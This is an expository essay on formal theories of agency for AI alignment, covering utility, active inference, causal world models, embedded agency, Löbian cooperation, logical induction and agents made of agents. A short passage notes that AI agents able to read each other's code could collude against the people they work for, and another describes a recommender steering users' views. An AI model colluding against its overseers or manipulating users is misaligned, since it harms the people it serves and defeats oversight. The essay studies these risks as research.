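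Sometimes the missing mathematics is already being developed nearby. In the late 1960s Dyson, who had begun as a number theorist, found a family of formulas that worked for the numbers 3, 8, 10, 14, 15, 21, 24 and so on, but he could not explain the list. As a physicist he had often met nearly all of these numbers as the dimensions of the simple Lie algebras, which describe continuous symmetries. The geometer Ian Macdonald was working out the connection at the same institute in Princeton. Their daughters were in the same class at school and the two men saw each other from time to time, but they never discussed their work.

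## The goals and beliefs of a single agent

Researchers can measure what AI agents achieve without defining an agent. One common measure is the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes about half the time. On a set of software tasks, it had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026, according to Levine. But this doesn't measure a system's goals, and the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. A drone with a harmless goal can also be dangerous if its map is wrong. If the map marks a motorway as the customer's address, the drone will set the pizza down in traffic. A definition of an agent that is useful for safety therefore has to cover both the agent's goals and its world-model, which is its account of how the world works and how the agent's actions change the world. Economists and neuroscientists have each developed such a definition.

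### Maximizing expected utility

Economists model an agent as choosing whatever it expects to lead to the best results. Suppose an infection is spreading through a hospital, and a gene in the bacteria is either on or off. Doctors cannot observe the gene, but it affects how many patients each of two treatments cures.

| | Gene on | Gene off |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 90% | 20% |
| Treatment B | 30% | 60% |

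A doctor who thinks the gene is on with probability 0.3 expects A to cure 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41% of patients and B to cure 51%, so chooses B. Then a test comes back positive, which happens 80% of the time if the gene is on and 20% if it is off. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the gene is on rises to (0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.63. The doctor now expects A to cure 64% and B 41%, and switches to A.

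In general, the agent has a probability for each hidden state *z* of the world. After each action, it uses its world-model to predict the next state. After each observation *x*, it multiplies the predicted probability of every *z* by *P*(*x* | *z*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It follows the policy π (a rule that gives its next action from what it has observed and done so far) with the highest expected utility,

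E_π[*u*(τ)],

where τ is a complete course of events and the utility function *u* scores it. The doctor's *u* is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it had a utility function whenever its preferences meet four conditions. The preferences are between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must not run in a circle. Small enough changes in the probabilities must not abruptly reverse a preference. Finally, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change which of the two the agent prefers. There is then a function *u* such that the agent likes lottery *L* at least as much as *M* exactly when

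Σ *L*(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ Σ *M*(ω)*u*(ω),

with the sums running over all outcomes ω. Only the zero point and the unit of *u* are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The conditions also show how to find *u*. Full recovery can be assigned a utility of 1 and no recovery a utility of 0. By the third condition, some chance of full recovery, with no recovery otherwise, is exactly as good to the agent as a guaranteed partial recovery. If that chance is 70 percent, partial recovery has a utility of 0.7. By the fourth condition, the agent can swap partial recovery for that 70 percent chance inside any lottery without making the lottery better or worse, so a 50 percent chance of partial recovery is as good as a 35 percent chance of full recovery.

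One argument for the conditions is that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of swaps that leaves it where it started. Competition may weed out such agents. But an agent can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function. In AXRP's 2022 interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gives the example of an ideal financial market. Suppose its traders together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later 150 of each. When they hold 150 of each, they might exchange one Apple share for one Google share, or two for one, depending on which traders grew rich along the way. The market's preferences depend on its history as well as its holdings, a possibility that the usual arguments implicitly exclude.

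### Predicting and acting

Updating by Bayes's rule means adding up probabilities over every possible state, which is hopeless when there are billions of them. In a picture that comes from neuroscience, an agent instead looks for the best approximation it can represent. The surprise of an observation is the logarithm of 1/probability, the quantity that Shannon's entropy averages. For a candidate belief *q*, the *variational free energy* is

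*F*(*q*, *x*) = Σ *q*(*z*) log₂(*q*(*z*)/*P*(*x*, *z*)),

where *P*(*x*, *z*) is the probability the agent gave, before looking, to state *z* together with observation *x*. This equals the surprise of *x* plus a penalty that measures how far *q* is from the belief Bayes's rule would give. The penalty is never negative, and it is zero only for the exact answer.

Suppose a doctor can hold only three beliefs about the gene: certainly on, certainly off, or an even chance. After the positive test, *P*(*x*, *z*) is 0.24 with the gene on and 0.14 with it off. The free energies are 2.06 bits for "on", 2.84 for "off" and 1.45 for an even chance, so the doctor settles on an even chance, which has the lowest, and still chooses treatment A. The exact belief, a 0.63 chance that the gene is on, would have a free energy of 1.40 bits. The calculation never uses the total, 0.24 + 0.14, and avoiding such totals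 saves work when there are many states.

*Active inference* extends this picture to action. The agent has a goal distribution *g*, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to make. It chooses a policy with a low *expected free energy*,

𝓕(π) = Σ E_π[log₂(1/*g*(*x*ₜ))] − Σ *I*_π(*z*ₜ; *x*ₜ),

with both sums running over time. The first term is how surprising the expected observations would be if *g* were the agent's prediction. The second is the mutual information between state and observation, or how much the agent expects to learn. An animal whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold surprising, and so looks for shelter.

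The two pictures translate into each other through

*u*(τ) = Σ log₂ *g*(*x*ₜ).

With this utility function, minimizing the first term of 𝓕 is the same as maximizing expected utility. Conversely, any bounded utility on observations gives a goal distribution proportional to 2 to the power *u*(*x*). For example, a utility of 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery gives a goal distribution with probability 2/3 for recovery and 1/3 for no recovery.

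The information term, which the utility maximizer lacks, can change the choice. Before the test, the doctor expects B to cure 51 percent of patients and A 41 percent. Seeing whether a patient recovers reveals 0.33 bits about the gene under A but 0.06 under B. With goal probabilities of 2/3 for recovery and 1/3 for no recovery, a recovery is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so B's lead of 10 percentage points is worth 0.1 bits, and an active predictor chooses A to learn more. With goal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a recovery is worth log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and the predictor chooses B. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, these two goals are the same because they differ only in the zero point and unit of utility.

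A utility maximizer values information only for its use in later decisions. If there is just one patient, it chooses B. If it expects to treat three patients in a row who all have the same bacteria, it starts with A, because what it learns from the first helps with the others (it expects 1.67 recoveries instead of 1.63). Levine describes the information term as a substitute for such planning that takes less computation. The substitute can lead to the wrong choice for the last patient, because no later patient can benefit from the information.

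### Systems that adapt to the effects of their actions

Both pictures describe what an agent does with its goals and beliefs, but neither identifies which systems are agents. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water as well as any object could, so one could describe it as choosing its size for that purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This excludes the rock, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

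"Discovering Agents" states this with causal influence diagrams, which are Pearl's causal graphs with added nodes for decisions and utilities. In its example, a mouse stands between two squares and steps left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so stepping right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse will step left. It will also step left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite its step.

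An experimenter can use such changes to distinguish the mouse's goal from the means to it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. But it still adapts to changes in where the cheese is even if getting cheese has no further effects, so the cheese is a goal in itself.

A thermostat fails the test because it would not change its behavior if someone connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room got cold, it would turn on the air conditioner and keep it running as the room got colder. But engineers who knew about the air conditioner would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. Similarly, they count an AI system and its training together as an agent,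 but generally not the trained system alone if it can no longer adapt. A language model might pass the test without further training, for instance if it stops using a command after reading that the command now deletes files instead of saving them.

The test can expose mistakes in arguments about safety. One earlier proposal for stopping a recommender system from pushing people towards extreme views was to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. An influence diagram seemed to show that the system would have no incentive to change anyone's mind. But suppose engineers fit the click model to data from past users, who had already reacted to recommendations. A change in how people react would then change the model and, through it, the system's policy, so by this definition the system may still be steering its users.

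The number of agents the method finds depends on which variables the experimenter includes. One common design for AI systems has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts their rewards. A detailed diagram of such a system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser diagram contains only one agent. The proof that the method finds the right diagram assumes that every agent responds perfectly to every change, but real agents do not.

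*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) looks for a consistent way to read a machine's internal states as beliefs in a decision problem, regardless of how the machine came about. This criterion is very permissive, since even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it acts on the world.

### What choices reveal about a world-model

An agent that keeps succeeding when someone changes how its surroundings work must keep track of what causes what. People have long suspected something similar. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but it is much weaker than its title, because the "model" can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

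In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved a result closer to that title. They consider an agent with a known utility function, whose decision does not affect the other variables that its utility depends on. Someone intervenes on these variables, or hides some of the agent's observations, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent responds to every such change with the best available policy, its behaviour determines the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility. This holds for all influence diagrams except a set of measure zero. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, its behaviour determines an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

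The proof relies on the points at which an agent changes its mind. Suppose an experimenter switches the gene on with probability α and tells the doctor what α is. Treatment A then cures a share 0.2 + 0.7α of patients and B a share 0.6 − 0.3α. These are equal at α = 0.4, so the doctor gives B below that point and A above it. An observer who knows that the doctor wants cures, but not what the doctor believes about the treatments, can watch for the switch and learn one equation:

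0.4 × (A's lead when the gene is on) = 0.6 × (B's lead when it is off).

In the doctor's world-model, A's lead is therefore one and a half times B's. The actual leads are 60 and 40 percentage points, but a doctor who believed that A cures 60 or 30 percent of patients and B cures 0 or 70 percent would switch between A and B at the same point.

To find the cure rates themselves, the observer needs further interventions. Suppose that in a share *q* of cases the gene is on and someone has made B useless, while in the rest B is sure to work and A is sure to fail. The doctor knows *q* but cannot tell the cases apart. A cures 0.9*q* of patients and B cures 1 − *q*, so the doctor switches to A at *q* = 10/19. From this value the observer can calculate A's cure rate when the gene is on, (1 − *q*)/*q* = 0.9. The example fits the theorem if whether A would cure a patient and whether B would are treated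 as two facts about the patient, so that the doctor's choice affects only which fact counts. Similar experiments give the other rates one at a time. They also give the arrows of the graph, because an arrow runs from one variable to another if setting the first changes the probabilities of the second while everything else stays fixed.

We can infer less from a less capable doctor. A doctor who is always within 5 percentage points of the best cure rate might switch anywhere between α = 0.35 and α = 0.45, so A's lead could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.9 times B's.

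The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in its environment. It also excludes most tasks in which actions have lasting effects, though *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on agents whose decisions affect the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act over many steps in an environment they can observe fully. The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability *P* of every transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

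√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = ½, an agent that does half as well as possible on goals with 101 steps reveals the probability to within 0.1. With 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01.

The proof again uses forced choices. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door. An observer could ask the agent to bet, by its first move, on whether a hundred presses will open the door at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The value of *k* at which the agent changes its bet is close to a hundred times the probability that a single press opens the door. An agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal even if an observer can't work out any of these probabilities from its policy.

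In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities quite accurately, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But these results depend on the agent's competence, so the recovered model describes how the world works, not necessarily what the agent believes. To recover the beliefs of the drone with the faulty map, we would have to assume instead that its actions would be almost optimal if its map were correct. The same algorithm would then return the drone's own world-model, including its mistakes. The theorem doesn't imply in either case that the agent stores the model in any recognizable form or uses it to plan.

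### Different goals behind the same behaviour

These methods all start from a known goal. If the goal is unknown, many pairs of goal and world-model fit the same behaviour. For example, a second doctor might want patients to stay ill and believe that A cures 10 percent of them when the gene is on and 80 percent when it is off, while B cures 70 percent when it is on and 40 percent when it is off. This doctor expects A to leave 90 or 20 percent of patients ill and B to leave 30 or 60 percent ill. The first doctor expects the same percentages to be cured, so both doctors make the same choice for every α.

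Experience would probably separate them, because after watching enough patients recover, the second doctor would correct the false beliefs and start choosing differently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a similar ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how the environment works and what the agent would do in every situation. They split an agent into a reward function, which plays the role of the utility function, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

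Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't help identify what they want. A planner that always produces the observed policy, combined with a reward of zero for everything, is about as simple as an explanation can be, and probably simpler than a realistic account of what the person wants and how they fall short of it. Any realistic account also has an almost equally simple opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and consistently chooses the worst way to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, so the comparison depends somewhat on the programming language, but they argue that it holds for any reasonable one.

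People manage to guess one another's goals, so they must share some assumptions about how people reason. It is far from obvious that these assumptions suit an AI system. Its developers often know the reward they used in training, but the system need not adopt that reward as its goal.

### Concepts that two agents share

Even if an observer extracts an agent's world-model, the model may divide the world into variables that mean nothing to a person. The philosopher W. V. Quine emphasized that two agents can predict equally well without having the same concepts.

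Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure that its concept has a translation in another agent's terms. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable must account for everything the observations have in common, so that the observations are independent once its value is known. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it can also be worked out from either observation alone. In that case, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of Alice's, whatever variable Bob uses, and only a natural latent guarantees this.

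For example, suppose each observation is the number of recoveries in a ward of 1,000 patients who all receive treatment A. About 900 recover if the gene is on and about 200 if it is off, so either ward's result is enough to tell, almost with certainty, whether the gene is on. Once the gene's state is known, the result in one ward gives no further information about the other. The gene is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and the theorem allows for small errors. Bob might never have thought of genes and might explain the second ward's result by the exact number of recoveries in the first. Alice can still translate Bob's number into the state of the gene by checking whether it is nearer to 900 or 200.

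Bob's choice also makes the extra condition necessary. He can always use one of the observations as his variable, so Alice's concept is safe only if she could work it out from either observation alone. She could not do this with a single patient in each ward, because one recovery under A raises the probability that the gene is on only from 0.3 to 0.66.

Natural latents do not always exist. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on what the two observations are and how likely every result is, which is a strong assumption for a person and an AI system. Wentworth and Lorell are somewhat encouraged that children learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks often arrive at similar internal representations. But a network may well have a translatable concept of temperature without having a translatable concept of harm.

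Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* takes a different approach to the same problem. As Levine describes it, the theory is about how an agent's concepts form out of the state it uses to make predictions. Like natural latents, it bears on whether an agent invents its concepts or whether they follow from what it has to predict.

### Whether the missing part is mathematical

Existing mathematics can express much about a single agent. Probability and information theory are enough to define the goals and beliefs of an agent with a given list of states and actions. Causal graphs let researchers test whether a system responds to the effects of its actions, and recover the world-model of a competent agent whose goal they know.

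The study of the bacterium *E. coli* may be missing a mathematical tool. The bacterium tracks the concentration of sugar as it swims, keeps going while the concentration rises, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe the cell as having goals and a model of its surroundings, but they model it as a system of chemical reactions. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that nobody knew how to get from the reactions to the goals. This gap is less definite than the one Kolmogorov found with continuous paths. Nobody has specified what would make an answer about the bacterium's goals correct, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out finding the answer from behaviour alone.

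Independent attempts also leave the same problem unsolved, which is another sign of a missing tool. Somebody has to choose the states for a utility maximizer or an active predictor, the variables for an influence diagram, and the observations for a natural latent. Each theory works well once these are chosen, but none explains how to choose them for a system that nobody understands yet. It is unclear whether solving this problem requires new mathematics or only a better idea of what to look for.

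A burst of results has appeared since 2022, most recently the theorems about decisions under uncertainty in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026). The arrival of capable AI agents, which gave people a reason to ask these questions, is a more likely cause than a new tool. A new tool would be the usual explanation, but Pearl's causal graphs were already about thirty years old in 2022.

The ambiguity about goals is different because it appears even with one gene and two treatments, so more advanced mathematics is unlikely to remove it. Observers need either evidence from inside the system or a defensible assumption about how the system turns goals into actions.

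## Agents inside the world they model, and agents made of agents

The doctor in the hospital examples stands outside the infection, has a fixed list of treatments, and can keep every possible state of the gene in mind. An AI agent acting in the world has none of these advantages. Its own actions can alter the hardware it runs on, and the world may contain copies of it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the problems that arise for an *embedded agent*, one that is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world.

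### Alexei and Emmy

"Embedded Agency" compares Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is "playing real life". Alexei presses buttons and sees pixels, so the game is a function from his actions to his observations. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. AIXI, an idealized agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works like Alexei. It assigns a probability to every environment a computer could simulate and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so none of these environments contains an AIXI.

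Emmy has no such clean boundary. If another robot runs the same code as she does, it is unclear whether her decision settles what one robot does or what both do. She also cannot store an exact model of a world that includes her own head. Bayes's rule works by ruling out false hypotheses, but the true one is not among those she considers. Because she can rewrite herself, she may have to decide whether to trust a successor whose reasoning she cannot follow. She is also made of parts, and a part she sets up to raise money for a project may propose plans that raise the money but wreck the project. Utility maximizers and active predictors, as researchers usually define them, are both like Alexei.

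### An agent that can prove what it will do

Suppose Emmy can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. If she knows that she will take the $10, taking the $5 has probability zero, and her expected winnings given that she takes the $5 are 0/0, which is undefined. Kolmogorov handled a similar case, conditioning on a great circle of a globe, which also has probability zero, by treating the circle as a member of a family. But Emmy has no obvious family of nearby decisions.

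An agent that relies on proofs can do worse, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 about Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Proofs can be coded as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Löb showed that it can prove "if φ is provable in Peano arithmetic, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ itself.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ" but does not prove φ. Then "φ is false" can be added as an axiom without causing a contradiction. The enlarged system proves that φ is not provable in Peano arithmetic. It thereby proves its own consistency, because a contradiction in the enlarged system would give a proof of φ in Peano arithmetic. Gödel's result rules this out.

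Suppose an agent searches for a proof of the statement *S*: "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. If *S* is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of *S* is then true, and so is the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent's axioms are enough to check this argument, so they prove "if *S* is provable, then *S*". By Löb's theorem they also prove *S*, so an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

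Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour does not reliably help. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It concludes that going right is disastrous, since a damaged agent would do many other foolish things. Forcing the agent to try every action now and then works better, but only if it faces similar choices many times.

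### Programs that read each other's code

The same theorem makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. But if the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing, a program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. It would be safe from exploitation, but it would also defect against a program that differed by one blank line.

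*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does. If "*A* and *B*" is provable, then *A* and *B* are each provable, so both programs cooperate and "*A* and *B*" is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove "*A* and *B*". Both programs therefore find the proofs they are looking for and cooperate.

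FairBots can be written in different programming languages, and can even use different axioms within limits, and still cooperate. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit them. But they also cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would score higher. To avoid this, PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. That proof needs a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against the program that always defects only because Peano arithmetic cannot prove the false statement that this program cooperates, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it cannot prove this.

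Levine reports that researchers have since checked arguments of this kind by computer in Lean. A real program can't search for proofs forever, but two FairBots that consider only proofs up to a certain length also cooperate if the limit is high enough. An AI found a gap in the published argument for this result, and the argument needed repair. How high the limit must be in practice is an open problem. Other researchers prefer programs that run the opponent's code instead of proving things about it. If each program cooperates outright a tenth of the time and otherwise copies what the simulated opponent does, the chain of nested simulations ends after nine on average.

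Löbian cooperation assumes that each agent can read the other completely. AI agents that can do this could also use it to collude against the people they work for, who cannot read them nearly as well. An agent may also have to act before its search for a proof has finished, and Löbian cooperation gives no guidance in that case.

### Prices for unproved statements

An agent that has not finished a calculation would like to express its uncertainty about the answer as a probability, but standard probability theory does not allow this. If *A* implies *B*, the axioms require *B* to be at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Any statement implies a true mathematical statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and anyone who obeys the axioms must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. De Finetti's argument about losing bets imposes the same requirement,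 since a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take money from anyone who has not.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakened de Finetti's condition. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in the statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and costs *Pₙ*(φ) on day *n*. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a procedure that buys and sells shares in response to the prices. It exploits the market if the value of its holdings can grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit them. Cryptographers also use polynomial time as their standard of feasible computation.

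*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter paper, sketches how results follow from this condition. If the price of a statement swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, so every price must settle down. Similarly, if the market kept charging 20 cents for "the *n*th digit of π is a 7", a trader who sold those shares would gain about 10 cents on each. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, provided nobody has a fast way to predict the digits.

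Garrabrant and colleagues proved that some computable procedure meets the condition. For any one trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. Each day, the procedure merges a growing number of traders into one and searches for prices at which the merged trader has nothing to gain. Garrabrant and colleagues had collected a list of properties that philosophers and logicians had asked for over the decades, including good calibration and trust in one's own later judgement. They designed the procedure to satisfy two of these, and it also satisfied ten more. Wentworth wants this kind of evidence before calling a definition a "true name".

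No computable method can have every property on the list, because none can be logically consistent in the limit and also become certain of every true generalization about the whole numbers as it sees more instances. The procedure, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "ultimately impractical", wastes computing power and may take an extremely long time to start behaving well. It also doesn't choose what to think about or what to do, so it does not settle which bill Emmy should take.

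### Worlds that are not on the list

A logical inductor helps an agent that has not worked out what its hypotheses imply. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, is for an agent whose hypotheses are all false. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example of how badly Bayes's rule can do in that case. An agent assumes that a coin has some fixed bias, but the tosses come in runs of 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. The probability it gives heads rises to about 2/3 by the end of each long run of heads, just before an even longer run of tails, then falls to about 1/3 by the end of that run, and it keeps swinging between these values forever.

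An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the members. The agent judges each policy by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set. In another of Gelb's examples, an opponent asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, expects to gain 5 cents a round. But the opponent knows the answers and can predict Bob's bets, so it asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only when he would be right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, declines to bet because her set contains every way of choosing the question, including this one. Bob would decline too if he had thought of such an opponent, whereas Ingrid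 only has to avoid assuming how the questions are chosen.

A reader of Gelb's essay doubted that being smaller than the world is always an obstacle to learning. Suppose a black box takes a network of points and lines, and reports either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. Yet a learner can find out which one the box reports by submitting a single network in which every point is connected to every other. Someone replied on the same page that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a learnable list of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe. That seems right, although an agent may not need an exact description to act well.

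Aryal, Azam and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for simple one-step decisions, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). Statisticians and philosophers such as Peter Walley and Isaac Levi had used sets of distributions decades earlier. Infra-Bayesianism adds a record of what the agent's plan would have earned in cases that later observations ruled out. This record keeps the agent's choices after an observation consistent with its original plan.

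In one test the agent chose between two slot machines, one that paid out 30 percent of the time and one that paid out 70 percent of the time. In risky worlds, the better machine also had some chance of making the agent lose 1,000 points. When 99 percent of the worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent given the wrong odds, 1 percent, fell a median of about 610 points short of the best possible policy. The infra-Bayesian agent fell 9.6 short, as did a Bayesian agent with the correct odds. When almost all the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent fell 39.6 points short because of its caution, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent.

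The same program handled a world that responds to the agent's policy. An open box contains $1, and a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only the closed box. Taking only the closed box yields $10α on average, where α is the predictor's accuracy, and taking both yields $1 + $10(1 − α). Taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55, and the agent did that. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the full rules, so it had nothing to learn. In general, someone still has to choose the set of distributions. A set that is too small leaves out the truth, and one that is too large makes almost every action look dangerous.

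### Kulveit's missing theory

Emmy's parts can have aims of their own, and she may herself be part of something larger. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit gives everyday examples of agents made of other agents, such as companies and their departments, or states and their citizens. He claims that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical theory of such agents. He makes the case in a conversation with the AI system Claude, after several failed attempts to write an ordinary introduction.

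Kulveit thinks such a theory should describe the whole and its parts with the same type of mathematical object. This rules out a model in which agents vote and produce a contract, because a contract is not an agent. The theory should be rich enough to describe real situations, such as a company gaining power at its employees' expense. Its objects should represent intentions, including goals about other levels, such as a company's wish for loyal staff. Ideally, it could also express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He compares the current situation to the time before game theory, when people's understanding of conflict was scattered across military manuals, gambling and board games.

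Jan Kulveit finds active inference promising because it treats everything as roughly the same type, beliefs. But in an interview (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*), he said it was far from a finished theory. It reminded him of physics in the 1920s, when people did not yet know which versions of quantum mechanics were equivalent.

One reader replied that a human mind is a poor example of a group of agents. The reader thought the idea was more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that the first very capable AI systems will have components that do not behave much like agents. The reader also asked if the important question is simply whether the agent at the top has the right goals. Kulveit answered that the whole need not be more powerful than its parts. For example, a university's tea appreciation society has some agency, but far less than its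 members. Another reader warned against using the same rules at every level, since in physics large systems often behave quite differently from their parts.

A reviewer who also doubted the hierarchical framing still wanted to know when a group counts as one agent, and suggested a small test. A choice shows a goal if, for some beliefs and some utility function, it is the only best choice. Suppose two people each decide between heads, tails and tossing a coin, and both toss. Each person's toss can show a goal, for example if they believe that the other will guess any fixed choice. But the pair's combined choice shows no goal, because no utility function over the four possible results makes a random mixture better than the best single result.

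### Combining agents by multiplying probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, come closer to Kulveit's requirements. They represent an agent by a probability distribution *P*ᵢ over outcomes, much like an active predictor's goal distribution, and let the logarithm of *P*ᵢ be its utility. They chose the logarithm because training a language model rewards it for giving a high log-probability to the text it sees. A group of agents with weights βᵢ that add up to 1 forms a new agent by *logarithmic pooling*,

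*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The alternative, *linear pooling*, takes a weighted average. A member gains from joining if its average utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

Suppose Ana and Ben, with equal weights, are deciding how to spend an evening.

| | Stay in | Cinema | Theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
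| Ana | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Ben | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

With logarithms to base 2, Ana's average utility is −0.541 under her own distribution, −0.601 under the linear pool and −0.519 under the logarithmic pool. Ben's averages are the same. The logarithmic pool multiplies their probabilities, which lowers the probability of any outcome that either of them dislikes relative to the others, so the outcome they both like becomes more likely. Ana goes to the theatre slightly more often than she would alone, but the extra evenings at home outweigh this.

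With only two outcomes, a group cannot benefit all its members. A member gains only if the group makes their preferred outcome more likely than they would, and the group's probability for each outcome always lies between its members' probabilities. In a group of two, if both prefer the same outcome, the one who gives it the higher probability loses. If they prefer different outcomes, both lose. Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, there are groups of every size in which every member gains.

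They also prove that linear pooling never benefits some members without harming others. A linear pool is like drawing lots for who decides. When Ben decides, Ana's average utility is at most Ben's, because Ben's own distribution gives the highest average log-probability to Ben's choices. The member with the lowest entropy has the highest average utility when deciding alone. Pooling therefore can't raise that member's average utility, and it lowers it unless everyone's distribution is the same.

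The theory fully meets Kulveit's first requirement. A pool of distributions is another distribution, and replacing a member with subagents that pool to it leaves the group unchanged. The theory can also describe some conflicts between levels. A member can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, and some sets of agents can never all gain, whatever their weights. But every agent can be split into any number of different subagents. The same behaviour therefore fits many descriptions, as it does with goals and planners, and the mathematics does not identify which subagents, if any, are really there.

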